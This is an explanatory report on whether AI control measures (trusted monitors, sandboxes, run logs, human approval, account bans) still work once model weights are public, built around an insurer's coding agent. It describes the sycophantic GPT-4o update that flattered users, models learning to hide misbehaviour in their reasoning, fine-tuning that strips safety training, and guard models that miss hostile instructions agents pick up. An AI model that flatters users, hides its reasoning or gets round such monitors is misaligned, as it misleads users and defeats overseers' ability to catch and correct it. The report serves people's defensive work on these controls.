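# Do AI control protocols mean anything once model weights are public?

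## What are AI control measures, and what changes when weights are public?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to run an AI model so that it does little harm even if it is trying to cause harm. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes the field as developing protocols for AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning they may not behave as people intended. The protocols detect and prevent unsafe actions, or restrict what the model can access. Researchers usually design them for a developer that keeps its model on machines it controls, where the developer can monitor the model, record its actions and stop it.

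Many models do not fit that description. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and anyone may download and run them. People often call such models "open source", although most developers do not release the training data or training code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed models, depending on the capability.

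### A coding agent and the parties around it

Suppose an insurance company wants AI to fix faults in its claims software. It needs a model, which is in practice a file of weights plus a program that does arithmetic with them. The file does not have to be very large. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes.

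On its own, the model only turns text into more text. To have it open a file or run a test, the insurer needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and memory. The scaffold sends the model a fault report and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to search the code for a certain function. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back, and the model makes its next request. After many rounds, this process produces a proposed change to the claims software. The model and scaffold together make an agent. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models for this kind of work, with a web browser, a Python interpreter and whatever functions the customer defines, and published basic scaffold code to go with them. In this set-up, the model can reach the insurer's systems only through the scaffold, which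 the insurer writes or chooses.

If the model is closed, the developer that trained it is usually also the host, the company whose machines run it. The insurer is the deployer, the company that puts the model to work and decides what the agent may do. Each round of the job goes through the developer's servers, so the developer can read the request, refuse it, or close the insurer's account. The developer sees little beyond that, because whatever the insurer does with a finished change happens on the insurer's own network.

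With an open-weight model, the insurer can download the file and run it in its own server room, which makes it both deployer and host and leaves the developer with no further role. It can also pay another company to host the model. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* page lists several companies that host the same model, and OpenRouter sends each request to one of them based on price or speed. Successive steps of one agent's job could therefore run on different companies' machines, with no single host seeing the whole job. There may also be adapters between the developer and the deployer, who train a released model further and pass on the result, called a derivative. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts them as a separate link in the chain.

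### Control and alignment

The insurer has good reason to be careful with an agent that can rewrite the software that pays claims. It might run the agent in a sandbox, with a copy of the code and no internet connection. It might keep a run log of what the agent was told, what it did with its tools and what they returned. It needs a way to shut the agent down, which can be as simple as ending the program and cancelling the agent's passwords. It might also use trusted monitoring, in which a second model, often a weaker one that the insurer considers safe, reads each proposed change and flags anything suspicious for a programmer to review.

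Each of these is a control measure. A control protocol is the fixed procedure that combines them. For example, every change goes to the monitor, any change that touches payments also goes to a person whatever the monitor decides, and the agent stops working if the monitor stops responding. The procedure is set in advance and is meant to limit the damage even if the model is trying to cause it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give a longer list of what a deployer can monitor for problems, including the model's inputs and outputs, internal computations and written reasoning. They find such monitoring versatile, widely used and good at preventing unintentional harm, but are less confident that it withstands attacks designed to defeat it. They also note that human reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much, and that a sandbox is of little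 use when the agent's task is to act on the outside world.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whereas control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by halting it. An aligned model would not try to plant a back door in the payments code, while a model under control might try, but the reviewer would catch the change before it took effect.

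Behavioural alignment and control also apply in different places. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates them in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Behavioural alignment is trained into the weights, while detection, intervention and access limits surround the model when it runs. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data blurs the line a little, because it also limits what the model can do. But it does so from inside the weights, by preventing the model from learning certain skills. Control in the sense that matters for the insurer determines which of the model's actions take effect, whatever its skills.

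### Four things that release changes

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why open-weight models are harder to manage than closed ones. Four of its points are directly relevant to control.

**Deployers can switch off safeguards that sit outside the model.** When a developer hosts a closed model, its filters run on its own machines, out of the customer's reach. A filter that comes with downloaded weights is a separate program, and it runs only if the deployer starts it. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable but still very valuable to release. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives the same assessment: the tools guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and they give other companies parts to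 build into products. An honest company like the insurer is more likely to never install the filter than to disable it on purpose. A firm that moves from a hosted service to downloaded weights loses protections it may never have noticed, and OpenAI warns in its model card that developers and enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match those built into its own products.

**The model can be altered.** Anyone who has the weights can train them further (fine-tuning) and so remove the safeguards the developer built in. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, that model can be fine-tuned on a single server and the smaller version on consumer hardware. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they think enough fine-tuning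 on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. How much effort this takes, which researchers call tamper resistance, depends on what the developer did before release.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on its own code, it may unintentionally produce a version that refuses less often than the one the developer tested. Researchers have also broken the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning services that some developers sell, but those developers can inspect the training data and reject it.

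Altering a model does more damage to alignment than to control. Designers of control protocols already assume that the model may be bad, so a worse model does not invalidate the design in principle, though it can make specific measures less reliable. For example, one way to monitor a model is with a probe, a small detector trained on the model's internal activity. The Frontier Model Forum notes that deployers generally have to retrain probes for each new version. A deployer that switches to a derivative and keeps the old probe may be watching for the wrong thing.

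**Copies of public weights cannot be recalled.** Casper and colleagues make this point with two OpenAI models. One is GPT-4o, a closed model that ran in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with identifying the fault, while OpenAI's account emphasizes its own monitoring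 and users' reactions. Either way, OpenAI could fix the problem without users installing anything, because it chose which version ChatGPT ran.

The other model is gpt-oss-120b. Its Hugging Face page has shown 3,626,226 downloads in one month. Some of these may be repeat downloads by the same company's servers, but a great many copies are on machines that OpenAI does not run. If the same fault had been found in this model a weekend after its release, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. But every copy already downloaded would have kept working as before, and a new system prompt would have reached only those who chose to adopt it. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that after release, attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and it would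 have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer whose weights have been released or leaked will in effect be unable to shut down the systems that others build on them.

The contrast is easy to overstate. OpenAI could recall GPT-4o but still shipped the bad update. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. Recall limited the mistake to a few days but did not prevent it. Downloaded weights also have an advantage, because nobody else can change the insurer's copy and make its agent behave differently from the one it tested.

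**No single party sees all the use of an open-weight model.** A developer that offers its model only through its own service can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse across all of them and cut off those who break its rules. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models generally don't allow this central monitoring. The insurer sees its own agent, a hosting company sees the requests that reach its machines, and the developer may see nothing at all. Models also pass through several hands, often in several countries, and are changed at each stage, which makes it harder to find out who introduced a fault and who should answer for it. Tse and colleagues concede that providers of closed models, though they can monitor usage, have only a narrow view of what customers do with the output. But a provider with a narrow view of every customer may still detect an attack spread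 over fifty accounts, which fifty separate deployers, each looking at its own log, would probably miss.

### A control measure belongs to a deployment

None of these changes affects the insurer's monitor, which consists of a second model, a rule about what to flag and a programmer with time to look. No part of the monitor is in the weights of the model it watches, so it stays in place if the insurer replaces that model, and another company that downloads the same weights doesn't get it. The same weights can run under a strict protocol at one company and under none at another, so the question of whether gpt-oss-120b is under control makes sense only for a particular deployment. OpenAI made the same distinction when it published a "model card" for the gpt-oss models instead of the "system card" that accompanies its hosted products. Its reason was that many different parties would build the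 models into their own systems and make their own decisions about keeping those systems safe.

Tse and colleagues describe release as decentralising control and moving the capacity for oversight from the developer to those downstream. In some respects, those downstream have more control than a customer of a closed model. The Frontier Model Forum includes adopters of open-weight models among those who can combine several detection methods. A deployer that holds the weights can attach probes to the model's internals, which the customer of a hosted service ordinarily cannot do, and can stop the model by switching off a machine it owns.

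Once a model's weights are public, no one can make a single decision that applies to every copy. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all of ChatGPT at once, but no one could do the same with gpt-oss-120b. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe responsibility for managing agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source communities, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe. Control measures are still possible after release, but whoever runs a copy decides whether to apply them. The insurer can apply them to its coding agent and has good reason to, while a criminal who downloads the same file can leave the monitor out.

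## Which control measures survive release, and for whom?

The insurer and the criminal have the same weights, so the people around the model must be the reason one agent is under control and the other is not. A control measure works only if someone can see what the agent does, judge whether it is acceptable and intervene in time. That person or company must also want to keep the measure running.

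These four conditions adapt an account of human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A broken stop button, for example, gives no causal power. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. The paper's example is a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

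With agents, it helps to separate observing from judging, because a log may contain every step and its owner may still not understand it. Several people and programs can share the work, as in the insurer's protocol, where the monitor observes, a programmer judges, and the scaffold intervenes by holding a change back until the programmer answers. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) adds that a deployer's access to the model, the machines and the logs determines which control protocols it can run.

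Release most affects the condition that someone must want to monitor the model. A developer that hosts a closed model can choose to monitor it whatever the customer prefers, but once the weights are downloaded, that choice belongs only to the deployer.

### Four deployments of the same weights

The insurer, with its monitor, run log and off switch, is the careful deployer.

A careless deployer might be a small online shop that downloads the same model to answer customers and issue refunds. The owner picks the first scaffold that works, gives the agent her own password and doesn't check on it again as long as the refunds go out. She means no harm and could stop the agent at any moment, but she sees little of what it does and rarely considers whether it acted correctly.

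The hostile deployer is the criminal, who wants an agent that breaks into companies. He is as able as the insurer to see what the agent does, judge it and intervene, but he doesn't want to prevent the harm.

In the remaining case, no one is in charge of the agent. Suppose an employee starts an agent on a rented server and then leaves the firm. The passwords still work, the server bill goes to an account that nobody checks, and the agent keeps running.

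For agents that run on downloaded weights, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Careful deployer | Careless deployer | Hostile deployer | No one in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitoring | Works if people review the flags | Usually missing, or nobody reads the flags | Absent, or serves the deployer | Works only if a flag pauses the agent automatically |
| Run logs | Work, mainly for review and repair | Help after an accident, if logging was on | Serve the deployer | Keep a record for whoever finds the machine |
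| Shutdown | Works | Works late, once the damage is visible | Available, but the deployer won't use it to protect others | Needs a preset limit or the host |
| Human approval | Works for a few important decisions | Weak, because people approve by habit | Absent, or serves the deployer | Stops the agent if the scaffold waits for an answer |
| Restricted permissions | Work | Work as far as the default settings are tight | Absent on the deployer's own machines | Work while the agent stays inside its scaffold |
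| Account bans | No use on its own machines | No use on its own machines | Possible only at a hosting company | Possible only at a hosting company |
| Central updates | Work if the deployer installs them | Often missed | Deployer ignores them | Nobody installs them |
| Safety training | Helps, but further training can weaken it | Helps without any effort from the deployer | Deployer can remove it | Stays in the weights |

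### Approval, permissions and the unattended agent

Human approval is a weaker measure than it looks. Nothing happens until a person agrees, but in practice people stop reading the requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code that can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Some users turn off the requests with a setting that lets the agent act freely.

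Most of the commands are probably routine, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Tests with dangerous commands are better evidence. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's comparison, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated reviewer blocked 937. People blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. But its data on real use also show that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people do read when they have a single plan to review and the decision matters.

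That is why human approval works for the insurer, which asks a programmer about changes to payments rather than every command, but does little for the shop. Whether the model's weights are public makes no difference here, because the approval step is in the scaffold. A tired reviewer does no better or worse with an open-weight agent than with Claude Code.

Restricted permissions require less attention from people, because someone sets them once and nobody has to stay alert afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists limits on network and file access, required approval before the agent runs code, and time limits on autonomous operation. It notes that such restrictions can reduce harm even if other safeguards fail. A scaffold with tight default settings gives the shop some protection even if the owner never opens the settings page. That protection tends to weaken over time, though. Anthropic's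 engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. The shop owner may well give the agent access to everything the first time a refund fails for lack of permission.

A hostile deployer may supervise an agent closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyberattacks in which Claude did much of the work while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Someone running such an operation also has reasons to keep logs and to want an agent that follows instructions, and could monitor it for sabotage just as the insurer does. The agent would then be under control in the technical sense, but that would not make its victims any safer.

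When no one is in charge of an agent, the outcome depends on what its control measures do when nobody responds. If the scaffold waits for approval before the agent sends money, an abandoned agent stops there. The approval step therefore works well in this case, even if it worked badly with an inattentive person. If the monitor only emails an employee who has left, the agent carries on. Passwords that expire after thirty days also help, because the agent loses access unless someone renews them. These are inferences from how the measures work, and they hold only while the agent stays inside its scaffold. A copy of the weights running elsewhere under different software keeps its safety training but not the permissions, the monitor or the approval step.

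### Measures that only a developer can operate

Account bans, identity checks, compulsory updates and monitoring pooled across all customers work because every request passes through machines that the developer runs. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes an intermediate arrangement, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. A developer can also keep hosting a model after publishing its weights, and all four measures still work for customers who use the hosted version. However, customers who object to these measures can avoid them by downloading the weights.

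Account bans are the most visible of the four. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Bans can also be part of a wider response, as with ScopeCreep, a malware operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Its operator tried to stay hidden, but OpenAI found the activity through its abuse detection, banned every associated ChatGPT account and worked with a code-hosting company to take down the malicious repository.

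Bans do not reliably keep attackers off even closed models. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers a probably Russian influence operation that had come back and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Attackers can also use stolen access keys, which at first make them look like paying customers to the provider. Anthropic describes attackers who stole their victims' AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

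Bans also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents ran into safety checks or account restrictions while trying to revive abandoned gadgets or remove surveillance advertising from their own televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks mostly accidental and said the company was fixing them. Users who do this work suggest that they are moving to models whose provider cannot disable their accounts, and Koebler expects the practice to continue on open-weight models that people run themselves. A ban can therefore move a user from a centrally monitored model to one without central monitoring.

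A banned attacker loses less when the alternative model is better. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A banned attacker still has to fall back on a less capable model and make the effort to set it up. Koebler thinks that effort puts the practice out of reach of many ordinary users, but a professional criminal is better placed to make it. Companies that host open-weight models can also ban customers, but unless they share their lists, a banned customer can move to another host.

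Know-your-customer checks establish who users are before they get access. The UK AI Security Institute describes them as a way to monitor use and grant access selectively. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that verified medical researchers might receive a model with fewer restrictions on questions about pathogens so that they can develop vaccines. Publishing the weights rules out this kind of selection. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that an open release exposes a model to all of them at once. A download site can collect a name and a purpose before providing the file, but the check happens only once, and anyone who passes it can share the file.

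Compulsory updates let a developer correct a fault for every customer, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o. They also let a developer change a control measure. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for four types of subscription. This replaced manual approval for many users without any action on their part, though they could choose another default.

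Updates to open weights are voluntary, so a correction may not reach every copy that has the flaw. Tse and colleagues warn that a few base models may sit under a large share of applications, so one unresolved flaw can cause related failures in many places. Corrections take longer to reach derivatives, since whoever adapted the model generally has to repeat their own training on the corrected version before their customers benefit. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This should work with the insurer, which wants a model without the flaw, but it will not persuade someone who chose the old version because of the flaw.

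The developer's pooled view of runs across customers is the hardest of the four to replace. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 runs. A deployer with 1,000 runs a month would expect to see it about once in eight years and would probably dismiss it as a one-off. A developer that sees ten million runs a month would expect about a hundred cases a month, enough to recognise a pattern and look for the cause.

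Pooling data also reveals links between events that seem unrelated. Anthropic disrupted several criminal groups that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. The groups used different tools and ways of working, and Anthropic concluded that they were part of one operation only after comparing their methods and aims. None of the companies they attacked could have made that comparison alone. The same kind of data supports research on ordinary use. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, in which Anthropic found that experienced users shift towards automatic approval but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Users who approve actions automatically may therefore still be monitoring them.

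The drawback of the pooled view is that the developer can read its customers' work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that comprehensive logging raises significant privacy concerns. The insurer may have chosen open weights so that no outside company sees its claims data. For a developer that has released its weights, Tse and colleagues suggest indirect substitutes: studying abuse of comparable closed models, examining derivatives that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with others. They concede that these substitutes are incomplete. The developer would learn what kinds of misuse to expect, but not who is misusing the model.

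### Is safety training all that is left?

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". If that were true for everyone who runs the model, AI control would end when the weights became public, since control protocols are meant for models whose safety training may have failed.

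The sentence belongs to a discussion of residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has taken its precautions. The claim is nearly right as a description of what the developer itself can still rely on after publishing a model. It can no longer apply the four measures above to downloaded copies, but each copy will still have the refusals it trained into the model on the day of release.

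Tse and colleagues call the removal of hazardous material from training data one of the most durable defences, since a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Ordinary safety training is much less durable. They note that an attacker can undo it with a small number of harmful examples, and can get the model to write those examples. To account for this before releasing its two Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. The modified versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. That finding supported the decision to release, and it did not depend on the safety training surviving.

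Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues assign know-your-customer checks and usage monitoring to distribution platforms and downstream deployers, which they call "the main remaining levers". They want adapters, hosting services and deployers to set up their own governance processes. They also still see a use for the removable filters that some developers supply with the weights. The sentence about safety training is consistent with all of this if it describes what the developer can do, but the rest of the framework contradicts it if it describes mitigation in general.

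Platforms and deployers differ in how much of the monitoring they can take over. A platform that distributes model files can see what people upload and download, and can remove a dangerous derivative. It cannot see what an agent does on the deployer's server, so it cannot judge or stop a particular action. The deployer can do both if it has set up the means and wants to use them.

The framework covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, which helps explain its emphasis on what survives in the weights. In misuse cases the deployer is often the adversary, so the measures they run protect nobody else. But safety training is also weak against such deployers, who can remove it or download a version with it already removed. It protects the shop more, because the owner has installed nothing else and has no reason to remove it. A developer weighing a release should therefore assume that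 many deployers will add no measures of their own. The insurer should plan for the possibility that safety training fails, and can do so by running its own monitor, permissions and off switch.

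## How can a deployer do the monitoring and logging itself?

The insurer has to build its control measures into the scaffold and its own network. A full set-up has five parts: narrow permissions, a checkpoint that every tool call passes through, a monitor model, a person who reviews what the monitor flags, and a run log that the agent cannot alter. Most of this is ordinary computer security, and the insurer could build nearly all of it around a closed model too.

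### From the model's request to the action

The insurer first gives the agent its own account instead of a programmer's. The account can read and change a copy of the claims code and run the tests. It cannot open the live claims database, send email or install a change, and its password expires every week. When a job needs more access, a programmer grants it for that job only.

Putting the same limits in the model's instructions is much weaker, because the model may not follow them, whereas an account with no access to the claims database cannot delete it, whatever the model has read. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports a test in which a user's message tried to override the standing instructions. The larger gpt-oss model kept to its instructions 78% of the time, compared with about 92% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

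The checkpoint is a small program inside the scaffold. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold sends the request to the checkpoint before running anything. The checkpoint compares the requested tool and its inputs, such as a file name or an amount, with a list of rules. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, the checkpoint can allow the call, return it to the model with an explanation so that the model can correct it, or block it and send a person the full history of the run. A cap on retries stops the model from retrying indefinitely.

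Fixed rules are very reliable when the request contains all the information they need. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a checkpoint with rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on simulated customer-service tasks. Without the checkpoint, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect. In the guarded runs, the checkpoint refused 1,702 calls, and none ran. Agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the checkpoint and 70.9% when it gave reasons for its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave no reasons, the rate fell to 68.9%, a drop that was probably not due to chance. The insurer should therefore have its checkpoint give reasons.

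Rules are less useful when the request doesn't show what the action will do. The *LEANGUARD* checkpoint could not determine the effect of shell commands, which can start almost any program. A coding agent needs such commands to run tests, so the insurer can restrict them to the sandbox. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a checkpoint can evaluate only the actions that pass through it, and they recommend combining controls at different layers.

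The monitor model handles questions of judgement. A rule can allow the agent to edit the payments code, but it cannot determine whether a particular edit is a sensible fix for the reported fault. The scaffold gives the monitor the fault report, the steps so far, the proposed action and the insurer's written policy, and the monitor returns a verdict with a short reason. If the monitor crashes or takes too long, the scaffold holds the action.

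A programmer then reviews the flagged actions and every change to payments. The programmer needs to see the same material as the monitor, along with the monitor's reason. They can approve the action, refuse it or end the run. The insurer has to keep the number of requests small to avoid approval fatigue. If nobody answers by the end of the day, the scaffold refuses the action.

### What the run log has to hold

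The log should let someone who was not there reconstruct the run. For the insurer's agent, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights file, with the versions of the scaffold and monitor | Repeat the run with the same software |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, fault report, monitor's policy | Distinguish a bad order from a bad response to a good one |
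| Written reasoning | The text the model produced before each request | Compare the plan with the action |
| Tool calls | "Delete the folder old_letters", with time and account | Put events in order |
| Results | "1,204 files deleted" | Establish what changed and what the model read next |
| Checks and approvals | Monitor passed the call, and a named programmer approved it at 14:05 | Find the safeguard that failed |

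The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file changes the code. A model's name is not enough to identify it, because many derivatives have similar names and a deployer may switch between them. Toyoda and colleagues record fingerprints for the software in their experiments so that others can repeat the experiments exactly.

The model's written reasoning is easy to lose. OpenAI tells deployers of gpt-oss to remove the reasoning from earlier turns before sending a conversation back to the model, so a log that the insurer compiles from the conversation at the end of a run would lack most of it. The scaffold has to save each piece of reasoning as the model produces it.

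The scaffold should also write the log, since a model's summary of its own work is not good evidence of what it did. The scaffold should record each request before running the tool, so a crash halfway through still leaves a trace. It should send each entry straight to another machine that the agent's tools cannot reach, where the scaffold's account can add entries but cannot change or delete them. This protects the log against accidents as well as sabotage. For example, an agent clearing disk space might delete its own log because the file is large.

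The log will contain claims data and possibly passwords, so the insurer has to limit who can read it. The insurer also has to decide how long to keep it, though the law requires some deployers to keep logs for a set time.

Suppose the agent needs space for a test and asks to delete a folder with the only copies of last year's letters to customers. If the monitor checks the request first, the scaffold holds it and the letters survive. If someone only checks the log an hour later, the letters are already gone, but the log shows which files the agent deleted and who approved the command, which helps the insurer fix the rule and prevent the next accident.

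The check needs to happen before the action takes effect. A change to the claims software does nothing until the insurer installs it, so a programmer can still review it the next morning. But an email or a payment may become impossible to undo within seconds. The insurer can therefore let the agent edit code in the sandbox without interruption and delay only actions that would take effect immediately outside it.

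### What holding the weights adds

Having the weights gives the insurer more to monitor and more control over the results.

The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer or use a tool. Providers of closed models often return only a summary of this text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks hosts to send customers the full reasoning unless the customer excludes it, so even a deployer that rents an open-weight model can usually read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor is a weaker model than the agent.

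Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on a choice the developer made in training. OpenAI states in the gpt-oss model card that it did not directly reward or penalise the models for what they wrote in their reasoning. Its earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI hoped that leaving the reasoning alone would let deployers build monitors that read it. But the reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so OpenAI tells deployers not to show it to users unfiltered.

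Later training can undo this choice. If the insurer rewards tidy-looking reasoning when it fine-tunes the model, it may damage the evidence its monitor relies on. If the model is a derivative, its maker may already have done this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

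A deployer can have the model reason for longer. OpenAI later found that models that do so tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software faults, the smaller model solved 60.7% on high, while the larger one solved 47.9% on low. The insurer might therefore get better repairs and more reasoning to read from the smaller model, although OpenAI did not measure how easy either model was to monitor in that test.

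The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, are harder to use. In gpt-oss, each layer, or stage of calculation, outputs 2,880 numbers for every word or part of a word. A simple probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high. Its coefficients come from training on examples of good and bad behaviour. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of the arithmetic, but the insurer needs suitable examples and someone who can extract the activations. A company that hosts the model for others will usually return only the text, without the activations.

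Nobody else can change the insurer's copy of the model, so tests of the insurer's monitor also stay valid for longer. Results from March still apply in June if the scaffold and the work have not changed much. A customer of a closed model may have to repeat the tests after an unannounced update.

Finally, a deployer that runs the model locally can keep its logs private. Tse and colleagues list such local use among the benefits of open weights when sensitive data must stay on particular premises. But deployers lose the view across many customers that a developer has, unless they share what they find.

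### Monitors that a deployer can download

The insurer does not have to train a monitor from scratch. Thinking Machines argues that access to fine-tuning lets defenders everywhere build their own protective tools, and cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as an example. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models to apply a written policy, and released it in two sizes in October 2025.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the deployer supplies a policy and the text to judge, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. An older kind of classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without seeing the policy, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the insurer can edit the policy instead. It might permit a change to the payments code only if the fault report concerns payments, then add an exception the following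 week. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises deployers on writing such policies, including definitions and thresholds.

The published results are mixed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that required models to apply several policies at once and gave credit only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The original gpt-oss models scored about 32%, OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI tool scored 52.2%. The strict scoring makes these scores lower than a deployer with one policy would see. But the test measured how well the models classify text, and the insurer needs a monitor that can judge a tool call in the middle of a long job.

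OpenAI's monitor and the insurer's agent both come from gpt-oss, so they may share blind spots. This is a reason to consider a monitor from another model family.

Meta designed LlamaFirewall, another free tool, for agents. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, one part blocks attempts to talk a model out of its rules, another detects when an agent has departed from its goal, and a third looks for insecure code. The insurer could use all three, especially the code check.

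Many guard models were designed for conversations, and the Mozilla.ai article *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* notes that most existing guardrails were not built for agents' operations. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes by comparing guard models on individual tool calls. It used two test sets that also appear in *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced a guard called TS-Guard. One set is based on agents that encounter hostile instructions in the material they read, and the other on users who ask for something harmful. The F1 scores below combine the share of unsafe calls a guard catches with how often its alarms are right. They range from 0, for a guard that never catches an unsafe call, to 100, for a perfect guard.

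| Guard model | Designed for | Hostile instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | Conversations | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Conversations | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | Agents | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| TS-Guard (7 billion) | Agents | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard (4 billion) | Agents | 93.0 | 75.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 do well when the user's request is harmful, which is close to what they were designed to handle, but badly when the request is innocent and the agent has picked up a bad instruction while working. A company that installs one of them for its good record with chatbots could end up with almost no protection against such instructions. StepGuard's developers ran this comparison, so its lead deserves some caution, but their involvement doesn't explain why the conversation guards do so much worse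 on one set than on the other.

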